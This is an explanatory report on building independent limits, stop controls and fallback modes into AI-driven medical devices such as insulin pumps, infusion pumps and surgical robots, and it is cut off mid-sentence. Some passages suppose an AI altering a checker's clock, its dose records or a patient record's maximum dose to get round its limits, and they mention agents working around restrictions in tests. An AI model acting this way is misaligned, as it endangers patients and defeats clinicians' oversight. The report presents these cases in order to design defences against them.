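In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which puts a simple component in charge of a complex one. They did this partly so that engineers could upgrade control software without stopping the machine it ran. Sha set out the reasoning in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but that engineers can't fully verify, a simple controller that they can, and a decision module that chooses between them. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which backed up its sophisticated flight controller with a simpler one derived from the older 747's.

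The decision module switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. R is the set of safe states from which the simple controller can do this. The module accepts a command from the complex controller only if every state that could follow is in R, so a system that starts in R stays there as long as the module accepts commands. When the module rejects a command, the simple controller takes over and, by the definition of R, keeps the system safe. The proof requires no assumptions about the complex controller, which could be a neural network or even issue random commands.

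It assumes that engineers know every state that could follow. Physics provides that knowledge for a simple machine, but nobody has an equally good model of a patient, who may exercise, fall ill or skip a meal. Insulin adds another difficulty, because an ordinary pump can do no more about an overdose than stop. A patient who received a large dose an hour ago may already be outside R, even if their current glucose level is 110 milligrams per decilitre, which looks safe.

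Researchers on automatic insulin delivery have built similar safety layers. In 2010, Hughes and colleagues at the University of Virginia described software "brakes" that scale back the pump's insulin as the estimated risk of low glucose rises. In 2013, Revert and colleagues proposed an outer layer that estimates how much insulin is still active in the body and raises the main controller's glucose target as the estimate nears a limit. This layer can be added to an existing controller, but it relies on that controller to respond properly to the new target. The Virginia brakes reduce the insulin directly, so they are the better model for a device whose main controller is an AI whose behaviour is uncertain.

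FDA's guidance also describes "supervisory layers" that control when a device switches between automatic and manual modes. But the agency doesn't intend the guidance to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and it asks manufacturers of machine-learning controllers to discuss their design and test plans with the agency.

### Therac-25

The best-known case of removing independent protection is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in a 1993 article, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

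The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. Without the target, that beam would give the patient an enormous dose. The earlier Therac-20 prevented this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check that the parts were in position.

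At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within a few seconds. One part of the program had already set up the strong beam used for X-rays and didn't register the correction, while another part positioned the turntable for electrons. The patient received the strong beam with nothing in its way. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

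The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position before firing only if a certain variable was not zero. The programmer had made the software add one to this variable on each pass, instead of setting it to a fixed value. The variable could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the button at that moment, the machine could fire with the turntable in the wrong place.

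After the Tyler accidents, a physicist discovered that the software of the older Therac-20 contained the same editing fault. The fault had blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers on that machine, but the hardware had stopped the beam each time. Its designers had only needed to identify the combination of beam and turntable position that must never occur, without foreseeing the fault that could cause it.

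The Therac-25 accidents are evidence that a safety check built into the software it monitors can fail along with that software. This applies to AI too, although the accidents can't show that AI is more dangerous than other software, because the Therac-25 contained no AI. Its small program failed through ordinary programming errors, which engineers could eventually find by reading the code. Reading the millions of numbers in a neural network rarely explains a particular mistake, so the case for independent limits is probably stronger for AI.

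### A worked limit on insulin

In this example, which uses illustrative figures, software adjusts the daily dose of long-acting insulin for someone with type 2 diabetes. The checker applies three rules: the AI may raise the dose by at most 4 units every 3 days, the dose may never exceed 40 units, and the AI may not raise it after a low glucose reading. The patient starts on 20 units. If the AI requests the largest allowed increase at every opportunity and no reading is low, the dose rises as follows.

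| Day | Increase | Highest possible dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | 24 units |
| 3 | Second | 28 units |
| 6 | Third | 32 units |
| 9 | Fourth | 36 units |
| 12 | Fifth | 40 units |

Raising the dose from 20 to 40 units takes five increases of 4 units, with four gaps of 3 days between them, so the dose can't reach the ceiling before day 12. The checker allows at most 1 + ⌊t/3⌋ increases by day t, where the brackets mean rounding down. The dose on day t is therefore at most 20 + 4 × (1 + ⌊t/3⌋) units, or 40 if that is lower.

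This bound is the same whether the model is excellent, badly trained or under a hacker's control, so the overseer can plan around it. A nurse who reviews the patient on day 7 knows that the dose can't have passed 32 units. The worst case is still serious. Over the first twelve days, the patient would take 360 units instead of 240, or 50% more.

The bound holds only if the AI cannot change the checker's clock or records. If the AI could move the clock forward by three days, it could make the next increase immediately. If it could edit the stored dose from 24 to 30 units, the next 4-unit increase would actually raise the patient's dose by 10 units, to 34. The interval rule must also count every increase, however small, or the AI could add 1 unit several times a day.

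Many harms remain possible within the rules. Someone who tests their blood with fruit juice on their fingers may get a reading of 220 when the true level is 75. The AI then raises the dose, and the checker allows it because no low reading is on record. As worded, the third rule would also allow an increase for a patient who has stopped testing, since that patient has no low readings. A better rule would allow an increase only after, say, three readings in the past three days, none of them low.

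A dose can also be within every limit and wrong for the patient. Failing kidneys clear insulin slowly, so a patient with kidney disease might need only 14 units. For that patient, the starting dose of 20 was already too high, and the checker would allow 24. It would let the AI cut the dose to zero, because all three rules limit only increases. Too little insulin usually does harm more slowly than too much, but a patient left on no insulin for weeks can become dangerously ill. The limits prevent a large, fast overdose, but the quality of treatment still depends on the AI, the data and the person reviewing them.

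### Reducing or rejecting an excessive command

When the AI proposes 30 units for a patient on 20, the checker could reduce the proposal to 24 or reject it and leave the dose at 20. Reducing the proposal keeps treatment going, which suits a pump that adjusts delivery every few minutes. A pump that rejected every slightly excessive command might give too little insulin after a meal, when the patient needs more.

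The drawback is that reducing a command can turn a nonsensical dose into a plausible one. Suppose a software fault makes the AI propose 500 units every day. The size of the proposal is evidence of a fault, but a checker that reduces commands will still allow 24 units, then 28, and take the patient to the ceiling by day 12, the fastest increase the rules permit. A checker that rejects commands leaves the patient on 20 units.

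The manufacturer can have the checker reduce proposals that are slightly too high and reject those that are far too high, with an alert to the clinician. The threshold for rejection depends on what happens if the old setting continues. For a daily injection, one more day on yesterday's dose is usually tolerable. A ventilator may have to respond within seconds, and keeping the old oxygen setting while a patient deteriorates could be worse than applying a reduced version of a strange command. Whether it reduces or rejects a proposal, the checker should record the original, since a rise in corrections may be the first sign that the AI has changed.

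### UpDoc

UpDoc, a recent American device, separates an AI conversation from a medical calculation. It helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281) through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case the insulin dose calculator d-Nav.

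The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes a web portal for clinicians, an app for patients, and cloud software with a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. In the portal, the clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rules for adjustment, and what happens if glucose is too low or too high. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses by typing, chatting or speaking. The cloud software then calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan. The summary doesn't specify which service does this calculation, but Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm's commentary, describes the dosing logic as a locked, deterministic algorithm (one that always gives the same output for the same inputs) and says that the language model handles only the conversation.

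UpDoc's limits resemble those in the insulin example. It changes a dose by no more than 20% at a time unless the clinician specifies another figure, and it can increase the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. Because a percentage limit compounds, four increases of 20% from 20 units give 24, 28.8, 34.6 and 41.5 units. At the shortest interval, the dose would reach a ceiling of 40 units on day 9 instead of day 12. With d-Nav, which allows increases at most once a week, it would take until day 21. UpDoc can also decrease the dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

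UpDoc locks if the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover. It stops adjusting the dose and tells the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan does cover the symptom, UpDoc may change the dose or lock, depending on what the clinician specified. This partly addresses the problem of a dose that is within limits but wrong for the patient, because a new symptom is often the first sign that something has changed.

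The locks work only if the software records the symptom. Suppose a patient says, "I was a bit shaky last night, but I'm fine now," and the Conversation Service records no symptoms. The Clinical Service would then calculate correctly from a false report. Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), also argues that the main risk is that the model will fail to extract and pass on the right facts, and recommends asking patients to confirm them. A language model could also introduce an error when it writes the message that contains the dose, such as writing 42 where the calculation gave 24. A device that gives instructions affects the patient through its messages, so the dose should come directly from the checked calculation, and the model should have no chance to rephrase it.

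FDA may not have reviewed a language model. Neither the company's summary nor the agency's decision summary mentions one. In June 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for the first medical device software to use "patient-facing large language models" (*UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Clinical AI Platform*, 2026, a press release reproduced by the investor Cathay Innovation). But after FDA published its discussion paper in August, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI.

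Possible explanations are that FDA reserves the term for devices whose medical function depends on generative AI, or that the company added a language model after the review. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics suggested that it might concern a newer clearance, but *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, from a second law firm, McGuireWoods, later connected it to the December clearance. Until FDA or the company clarifies this, the clearance is weak evidence about how reliably a language model collects facts from patients.

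The clinical evidence is also more limited than the publicity implies. UpDoc submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests to the FDA, but no clinical tests. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023), the trial people usually cite, randomly assigned 32 adults to usual care or to a smart speaker that asked about their glucose each day and adjusted their insulin under a plan their clinician had approved. Nayak and Vakili are co-founders of UpDoc. After eight weeks, 81% of the speaker group had their glucose under control, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. The median time to the right dose was 15 days with the speaker and more than 56 days without it.

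Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, the dangerous form of low glucose. There were 11 milder episodes in the speaker group and 10 in the usual-care group. With only 16 people using the speaker, zero severe cases is compatible with a true risk as high as 17% over eight weeks. Most of the benefit probably came from adjusting more often, since the speaker group had an average of 7.3 automatic adjustments each, compared with 1.6 adjustments in the usual-care group. This supports making frequent changes within limits set by a clinician.

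The trial is weaker evidence about the product on sale. Its software followed fixed rules, and Vakili, now UpDoc's chief executive, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that it was an earlier research system. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that the company was founded three months after the trial ended. Vakili also said that physicians still double-check the system in use, which seems wise given the evidence.

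### How updates and learning can remove a limit

An update can still remove or break a limit that the AI can't change. An installer can overwrite the clinician's settings with defaults. A programmer may move the checker into the main program to make it faster, or a new glucose meter may report in millimoles per litre to software written for milligrams per decilitre. The software would then treat a high reading of 10 millimoles per litre as 10 milligrams per decilitre, which is low enough to be a medical emergency.

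Continued learning, in which a model keeps adjusting itself after sale, can change the AI's limits as well as what it proposes. If the limits are fixed, only the proposals change, and the bound in the insulin example still holds. But some checkers base their limits on estimates, such as how strongly a particular patient responds to insulin. If the AI updates that estimate, it also changes the limit. The manufacturer can avoid this by freezing every value that the checker uses, or by confining each one to a range that only a person can widen.

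In the United States, a manufacturer can give FDA a predetermined change control plan that lists some future changes and the tests each must pass. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make each listed change without a new application, provided that it passes its tests. Similarly, under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

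UpDoc's plan shows how such a document can both protect and weaken limits. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decision-making unchanged. Updated software must pass all its tests, and imported data must match manually entered values exactly. These requirements rule out an update that uses a language model to calculate doses. FDA could still clear such a version, but the company would have to apply.

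However, the plan also allows UpDoc to change the maximum insulin dose that a clinician can configure, the default glucose target, the number of readings in an average, and the definitions of symptoms that the system recognises. All of these affect how much insulin patients may receive, although none makes the logic less deterministic. If the company raised the configurable maximum from, say, 100 to 200 units, a clinician's typing error could have twice the effect. The company's summary says that such revisions must not alter clinical decision logic, and each change needs a risk analysis and clinical review. Even so, a stricter plan would let the manufacturer tighten limits but require a new application to loosen them.

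Requiring deterministic logic also does not ensure that the inputs are correct. A new model in the Conversation Service could misinterpret patients more often even if the dosing code did not change. Innolitics advises manufacturers to manage prompts, models and thresholds as controlled parts of the software, so that replacing the model triggers the same checks as changing the code.

### When the AI can use tools

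Limits on doses are not enough once an AI can also order tests, send messages or write to medical records. UpDoc's press release, reproduced by Cathay Innovation, describes adjusting medication, helping with laboratory orders and documenting care in the patient's record. This is a broader range than the insulin instructions in the FDA documents. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. Steptoe expects each later product to give language models a slightly larger part in the decision.

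An AI with write access can undo a limit indirectly by changing the data the limit depends on. For example, a checker might read each patient's maximum dose from the hospital record, which the AI has permission to tidy. The AI finds an old medication list, raises the maximum from 40 to 60 units because of it, and later proposes 50 units. The checker approves the dose because it is below 60. To prevent this, the checker needs its own copy of the limit that only a clinician's login can change.

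Permissions should be as narrow as the task allows. An AI that follows up diabetes patients might be allowed to read their glucose values, draft a note and request one particular blood test, but not open other patients' records or sign a prescription. It should have its own account, because with a doctor's login it could do everything the doctor can. The hospital's servers should enforce these permissions, because the model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt such as "never change the maximum dose". General-purpose AI agents have sometimes worked around restrictions in tests, so a manufacturer should plan for the agent to use any permission it has.

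Actions that nobody can undo should wait for a person's approval. A draft note is easy to delete, but a patient may act within minutes on a message telling them to stop a medicine. The approval should cover the exact action, including the patient, drug and dose, and should lapse if the AI changes any of these. Requiring approval for everything would overwhelm the clinician with requests, so McGuireWoods recommends that healthcare providers define where an AI may carry out a physician's protocol by itself and where a physician must step in.

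The AI should have no access to its own settings, including its prompt, its list of tools, the thresholds for alerting a clinician, and the logs people would check for mistakes. If the AI needs a new permission, it can request one, but someone with the authority to refuse has to grant it, using an account the AI can't reach.

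## Making the device stop, yield and hand over control

Built-in limits block the most dangerous commands, but a dose within the limits can still be wrong for the patient. When it is, someone has to stop the AI and take over the treatment. Stopping a medical device can injure the patient too, so the manufacturer has to work out what the device will do in the minutes after the operator presses the stop button.

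### Why "off" is rarely the safe state

Stopping a machine safely is easier in a factory than in a hospital. A European Commission document on machinery describes an emergency stop as a device that halts hazardous functions as quickly as possible without creating further risks. These two aims seldom conflict on a metal press, because a press that isn't moving rarely hurts anyone, but they often conflict in a hospital. A patient who can't breathe unaided can suffer brain damage within minutes of a ventilator stopping. Noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, wears off in a few minutes, so the patient's blood pressure falls soon after the pump stops. A surgical robot that loses power may let go of a torn artery.

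The safe state is the condition that carries the least risk to the patient when automatic operation ends. It differs from device to device.

| Device | If it simply switches off | Safe state | What can make that state unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | A patient who can't breathe unaided gets no air | Keeps ventilating at fixed settings that a clinician has approved | A change in the patient's lungs |
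| Pump giving a blood-pressure drug | Pressure falls within minutes | Keeps infusing at a fixed rate | Bleeding, a change in anaesthesia or an empty syringe |
| Robot holding tissue | The grip may open, or the instruments may stay stuck inside the patient | Arms stop, cutting current goes off, and the jaws hold until the surgeon releases them | Bleeding that the stopped arms can't treat |
| Insulin pump | Little harm at first, but a wearer with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours | No insulin if glucose is low or falling fast; otherwise the wearer's preset background rate | A meal, exercise or illness |
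| Advising device | Clinicians may take its silence for good news | Withdraws its output and shows that it isn't working | More cases than staff can handle without it |

An insulin pump has two safe states, suspended delivery and preprogrammed delivery, and the device must switch to the right one. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, the protocol for a trial of closed-loop insulin delivery, describes a system that suspends insulin when sensor glucose is at or below 4.3 millimoles per litre (about 77 milligrams per decilitre) or is dropping rapidly. If the sensor reading disappears, the system starts preprogrammed delivery within 30 minutes. A few simple rules can determine which state to use, and they should work without the AI.

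A device that only gives advice can still harm patients when it fails, so its screen has to show whether it found nothing or stopped working. If software that flags possible strokes crashes and leaves an empty list on the screen, a radiologist may reasonably conclude that no urgent scans are waiting.

Every safe state in the table is safe only for a limited time. A fixed ventilator setting may suit the patient now and be wrong in an hour, so the manufacturer should specify how long each state is likely to remain safe and who has to respond before that time runs out.

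### Starting and ending automatic control

FDA's 2023 guidance and the standard IEC 60601-1-10 (IEC, 2007) both set out how closed-loop devices should enter and leave automatic mode. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) developed the standard with ISO.

FDA calls the information a device needs before it begins automatic control its entrance criteria. For a pump that controls blood pressure, a manufacturer might require a steady signal from a sensor connected to an artery for two minutes, an arm-cuff reading within 10 mmHg of that signal, 30 minutes' supply of the drug, and a target that the operator has confirmed. (These figures are illustrative.)

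The cuff is there because a sensor can give a steady but false reading. The arterial sensor usually sits on a stand beside the bed, level with the heart. If it slips 20 centimetres below the heart, it reads about 15 mmHg too high. A controller set to 65 mmHg would then hold the true pressure near 50 while the screen showed 65.

"Exit criteria" is more confusing because FDA defines it as the information the device gives the user when automatic mode is ending, but also uses it in the guidance for the conditions under which a device changes mode. A manufacturer needs to write down both. Conditions for ending automatic control might include the operator's command, a fault, or a change in the patient's condition that takes it outside the range the algorithm can handle.

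IEC and FDA both define fallback mode as the mode or state that follows when the controller stops operating because the device has detected a fault. FDA recommends that nothing in this mode impede the user from safely taking over.

Under this definition, a fault that the device fails to detect never triggers the fallback. Sensor readings that drift slightly each day are harder to detect than a disconnected sensor. FDA added sensor failure and calibration drift to the final guidance after Medtronic and GE asked it to (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*). The agency suggests monitoring sensors where necessary, so that the device can switch to a backup sensor or to fallback mode.

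FDA's guidance gives no specific advice on machine learning, but FDA still asks for a description of the model, its training, and how well the patients in the training data represent the intended patients. The IEC standard has included neural networks in its scope since 2007. The lack of specific FDA advice probably matters less for fallback than for normal operation, because a fallback mode should run without the learned model. It matters more for the entrance criteria, because a network trained on adults may behave unpredictably with a child. The manufacturer should therefore turn the limits of the training data into conditions that the device checks before it starts.

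### What the operator must see when the mode changes

FDA's recommendations on the user interface cover each of the main transitions.

| Transition | What the device should show or ask for |
|---|---|
| Automatic mode starts or changes | The current mode and the conditions for entering and leaving it |
| Control approaches its limits | A warning, for example that delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target |
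| Fallback mode begins | The reason, the current mode, how much drug the patient has received, the history of vital signs, and how to fix the problem |
| Automatic mode resumes | A request for details of any treatment the operator gave in the meantime |

The request in the last row protects the built-in limits. If a nurse gave a dose by hand during the interruption and the device has no record of it, the limit checker's running total is too low, and automatic control could take the patient over the maximum.

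The final draft of the standard's second amendment (IEC, 2020) requires that the operator be able to see at least the current values of the target, the controller's output, the variable the device is controlling, and any other patient measurement the controller uses. The device must also be able to log all of these.

The controller's output is the easiest of these to neglect and may be the most informative. Suppose a patient is slowly bleeding while a closed-loop pump holds the blood pressure at 65. The pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure is normal, but the pump has tripled the drug rate to keep it normal. FDA warns that closed-loop control can hide deterioration like this. An operator who takes over and sees only the blood pressure might conclude that the patient is stable and reduce the drug.

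### How often automatic control ends

Experience with insulin pumps suggests that manufacturers should treat the end of automatic control as routine. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial in adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, recorded an average of 1.2 exits from automatic mode per person per week, although participants spent more than 94% of the time in that mode. About a quarter of the exits occurred overnight. At these rates, a wearer would have around 62 exits a year, 16 of them at night.

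The pump itself initiates many of these exits. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a trial of two insulins in Medtronic's 670G pump, lists 1,194 exits by reason. Wearers turned off automatic mode or suspended the pump in 180 cases (15%). In 359 cases (30%), the pump left automatic mode because glucose had been above 300 milligrams per decilitre for an hour or above 250 for three hours. The reason for 317 exits was not identified.

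There is a reasonable argument for ending automated dosing when glucose stays high. The cause may be a blocked tube, which no dosing algorithm can clear, so a person needs to look. But the pump then hands over control while glucose is still high, possibly to someone who is asleep, and the preset rate that takes over may deliver less insulin than the algorithm did.

In other cases, the 670G left automatic mode more gradually. If automatic delivery stayed at its maximum for four hours, or at its minimum for two and a half, the pump spent 90 minutes on a fixed "safe basal" rate before exiting. An intermediate stage like this gives the wearer time to respond, provided the fixed rate is safe for that long.

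*Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* reports that all existing closed-loop insulin systems return to the user's preset basal rate when the system fails. If that rate is wrong, the wearer may have persistently low or high glucose. While the software is running, it can hide the error by correcting for it every day. The pump could use recent insulin deliveries to propose a new preset rate, which the wearer or clinician would have to approve.

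### From the button to the safe state

The stop button should be wired to the limit checker or directly to the actuator's own circuit, so that a stop command reaches the motor without passing through the software that calculates doses. Designers often give such a switch two contacts and compare their signals. If the signals disagree, the device should enter a safe state by default. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015) analysed reports that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013 about surgical robots. They list a fault in which the two leads of one switch gave inconsistent signals and the robot entered a safe state in response.

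A stop command takes priority over everything the AI has sent or will send. If three AI commands are already waiting in the pump's queue and the pump works through them in order, it will carry out all three before it stops. The checker should instead empty the queue and refuse new AI commands until a person restarts automatic control.

The operator needs to know that the command has worked. It is better to show two messages than one, with "stop received" appearing as soon as the signal arrives and "automatic control ended" when measurements from the motor confirm it. Without the first message, people press again. A second press must do nothing, because if the same button stops and restarts the device, an anxious operator could restart it by accident.

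Next the device moves to its safe state, which may take a moment. For example, a robot that is closing a clip may finish closing it before halting, as described earlier for critical steps. The manufacturer should set a maximum time for reaching the safe state and have the checker enforce it.

After stopping, the device should stay in the safe state. Factory stop buttons often latch, so they stay down until someone releases them, and releasing the button shouldn't start the machine. A medical device needs the same rule in software. It has to remain stopped after a reboot, and restarting should require a separate, deliberate action after the device has rechecked its entrance criteria. On the Therac-25, operators could resume treatment after a malfunction by pressing a single key.

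Barring a device from restarting itself can also cause harm. Someone who suspends an insulin pump before a shower and forgets to restart it may be seriously ill by the next morning. When the wearer suspends the pump, it can offer a choice between stopping for 30 minutes and stopping until they restart it. If they choose 30 minutes, the pump is following their instruction when it resumes. It should resume at the preset rate and return to automatic control only when the wearer requests it.

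### When the main software has frozen

A stop button on a touchscreen is useless if the screen has frozen. Engineers therefore add a watchdog, a separate timer that the main software has to reset at regular intervals. If the software freezes, the timer runs out and triggers the safe state without anyone pressing a button. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 28 reports in which a watchdog on one of a robot's communication links tripped because the link had become too unreliable for normal operation.

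The usual response in industry is to cut the power, which suits a robot's cutting current but not a blood-pressure drug. The part of the pump that survives a crash has to keep infusing that drug. A small processor in the pump can store the fallback rate and drive the motor without the main computer. The operator then needs physical controls connected to the same processor, including a way to change the rate, because otherwise the infusion would continue outside the operator's control.

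The device should test its stop circuit at every start-up, since a broken one goes unnoticed until someone needs it. Staff also need a last resort that involves no electronics, such as a clamp for the tube or a hand-operated bag for ventilation.

### Two operators or two devices

Several people may have controls for the same device. In robotic surgery, as Alemzadeh and colleagues describe it, the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and can't see the robot's arms moving around the body. An assistant stands at the bedside and may be the only one to notice if an arm presses on the patient's face, so the assistant's stop control must work even while the surgeon is commanding a movement. A workable rule is that anyone may stop the robot, but only one named person may restart it, after the person who stopped it agrees.

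That rule settles who can halt a robot, but a drug infusion also needs a rule for conflicting settings. A nurse at the bedside might lower the rate of noradrenaline while an anaesthetist at a central station raises it. If the latest command wins, the rate may swing between two values without either person understanding why. In the sedation example, the lower dose generally prevailed, but too little noradrenaline can kill, as can too much. Only one person at a time should therefore control the rate, with their name on both screens, and the other should have to request control.

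Two closed-loop devices can also interfere with each other. FDA gives the example of one loop controlling blood pressure and another controlling the depth of anaesthesia. Anaesthetics often lower blood pressure, so the pressure loop compensates with more noradrenaline. If the anaesthetic loop then stops, the anaesthetic's effect wears off while the extra noradrenaline is still running, and blood pressure rises. When one device enters its fallback mode, it should notify the other. If the devices can't exchange that information, the alarm on the first should remind the operator to check the second.

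### What surgical robot incidents reveal

Alemzadeh and colleagues examined 10,624 reports on surgical robots, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. The reports show what happens when a complicated machine stops in the middle of treatment, but not how often AI acts against its operator's commands, because a surgeon controlled these robots' movements.

System errors account for 536 of the reports. In these, the robot displayed an error code or entered a recoverable or non-recoverable safe state. The team could clear recoverable faults and continue. The most common type, whose codes appear 213 times, arose when two sensors on the same joint gave conflicting positions. A motor voltage too far from its expected value, with 31 reports, led to a non-recoverable state.

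Surgical teams restarted the robot in 231 of the 536 cases, switched to a non-robotic operation in 330 (62%), and rescheduled the operation in 133. Some cases involved more than one of these. Switching to a non-robotic operation hands control entirely to the surgeon, and it works only if the surgeon can remove the robot's instruments, has conventional ones ready and still knows how to use them. The 62% figure probably overstates how often an error ends a robotic operation, because a team that clears a fault in ten seconds may never report it. Reporters linked 23 injuries and one death to system errors.

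Failures to stop are harder to count. The study's "unintended operation" category contains 1,078 reports, with 52 injuries and two deaths. Some describe movements that nobody could stop or instruments that started without a command, but others describe instruments that didn't work or that the robot didn't recognise. The total is therefore an upper limit on the reported failures to stop within this category. The true number of incidents is unknown because many go unreported.

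Individual reports give examples of the harm. In 2008, an arm holding a stabiliser against a beating heart moved without explanation and damaged the left ventricle. In 2010, forceps that had felt stuck jumped forward and punctured an artery during a heart bypass. In 2012, another arm jumped, and its forceps tore an artery in the chest wall. Surgeons converted the 2008 and 2012 operations to open surgery.

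A stop button would probably not have prevented the two jumps, because such a movement can be over before anyone reacts. Speed and force limits enforced by a separate checker offer better protection. The button is more useful against a movement that continues, and it gives a startled team time before they have to trust the arm again. The IEC is drafting a revised safety standard for surgical robots (IEC, 2026).

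### Handing over without a jump in treatment

Suppose the AI has been giving a patient 12 millilitres an hour of noradrenaline, and the operator switches to manual. If the pump returns to the last manual setting, which was 4 that morning, the dose drops by two-thirds when the operator is least prepared for it. The alternative is to start manual mode at 12, the rate the pump is already delivering, and let the operator change it from there. Control engineers call this bumpless transfer.

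The running totals should also carry over, along with an estimate of the drug still active in the body and the limits the clinician has set, but the AI's queued commands should not. The target should stay visible, marked as a reference so that nobody thinks the device is still working toward it. The current rate needs more care, because a sensor fault may already have pushed it too high. If there is reason to doubt the rate, the device should display a warning and offer a safer value next to it.

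Returning to automatic mode can also make the rate jump. Many conventional controllers calculate the rate as K × e + S, where e is the gap between the target and measured pressure, K is a fixed factor, and S is a correction that builds up from past errors. If S keeps growing while a nurse is in control, the controller resumes with a large correction for a problem the nurse has already been treating.

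The remedy is to choose S so that the first automatic rate equals the manual one. Suppose the nurse is giving 8 millilitres an hour, the pressure is 10 mmHg below target, and K is 0.1. The device sets S to 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 7, and the controller starts at 1 + 7 = 8. If S had grown to 12 in the meantime, the controller would have started at 13, a jump of more than 60%.

If a neural network has no quantity like S that an engineer can reset, which may be the case, the limit checker can restrict how fast the rate changes in the first minutes, perhaps to half a millilitre an hour each minute. This gives the operator a chance to notice a bad command, though it doesn't correct it.

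A surgical robot's instruments can jump when it resumes after a pause, because the surgeon's hands may have moved while the instruments stayed still. If the robot moved the instruments to match the hands, the instruments would sweep through whatever lay between. The robot should resume only after the surgeon has brought the handles back into line with the instruments, and the screen should show which instruments are holding tissue.

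A handover in either direction needs someone to receive it. A reasonable test is whether the operator has read the reason for the handover, the current rate and the recent trend, and then pressed "accept". Until somebody accepts, the device should stay in its fallback mode and keep sounding the alarm, so the fallback has to remain safe for at least as long as an operator realistically takes to respond.

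### A worked example: a blood-pressure infusion loses its sensor

FDA's example of fallback is a drug pump that, when its sensor comes loose, alerts the user and continues at a predetermined level. The agency doesn't specify how to choose that level, although the choice can matter a great deal.

In this illustration, a closed-loop pump gives noradrenaline to hold a patient's mean blood pressure at 65 mmHg. Each millilitre an hour raises the pressure by 3 mmHg once the drug's effect has stabilised, so the pressure is P + 3r, where P is the pressure without the drug and r is the rate. Real patients respond less predictably. When the sensor fails, the pump could stop, hold its last rate, or revert to the preset rate of 15 millilitres an hour that a doctor entered that morning.

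The first patient depends heavily on the drug. P is 35, the rate is 10 millilitres an hour, and someone unplugs the sensor by accident. The second patient has a P of 53 and needs only 4 millilitres an hour, but the sensor read falsely low for eight minutes before it failed, and the controller raised the rate to 30 in response. The third patient was very ill when the doctor chose the preset but has since recovered, so P is 59 and the rate is only 2.

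| Patient | Pressure if the pump stops | If it holds the last rate | If it reverts to the preset | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the drug; sensor unplugged | 35 | 65 | 80 | Stopping |
| Sensor read falsely low before failing | 53 | 143 | 98 | Holding |
| Has recovered since the doctor chose the preset | 59 | 65 | 104 | Reverting |

Each option is the worst choice for one of the three patients. Stopping the drug is dangerous if the patient needs it, holding the current dose is dangerous if the fault has already made it wrong, and switching to a preset dose is dangerous if the preset is out of date.

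A better rule might be to hold the median rate of the last 30 minutes. If the first and third patients had been steady over that time, their rates would stay at 10 and 2. The second patient's rate would return to 4, because eight minutes of false readings can't shift a 30-minute median. All three pressures would settle at 65. The rule would fail if the sensor had been wrong for most of the 30 minutes, and it would underdose a patient who had just begun to need much more of the drug.

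No fixed rate can adjust to changes after the sensor is lost. If the first patient starts to bleed and P falls from 35 to 20, holding the rate at 10 gives a pressure of 50. The preset of 15 would give 65, but only by luck. When the pump raises the alarm, it should therefore start taking arm-cuff readings every minute or two. A cuff is too slow for fine control, but it would soon detect a pressure of 143 or 50, and the operator could correct the rate by hand.

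When someone plugs the sensor back in, automatic control should stay off. The pump first checks that the signal is steady and matches the cuff reading, then prompts the operator to enter any drugs they gave during the interruption. If the operator approves the restart, automatic control begins at the rate the pump is already delivering.

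## Giving the operator time to notice and act

A fallback mode protects the patient only if someone arrives while the mode is still safe. Similarly, if the manufacturer expects an operator to catch a fault, the operator must have time to do so before it harms the patient. The manufacturer therefore has to estimate how fast the harm develops and how fast people respond.

### The timing condition

A fault that needs a person to end it goes through six steps. The device detects the fault and raises an alarm. The operator notices, decides what to do and gives a command. Then the device halts. Oversight can prevent the injury only if

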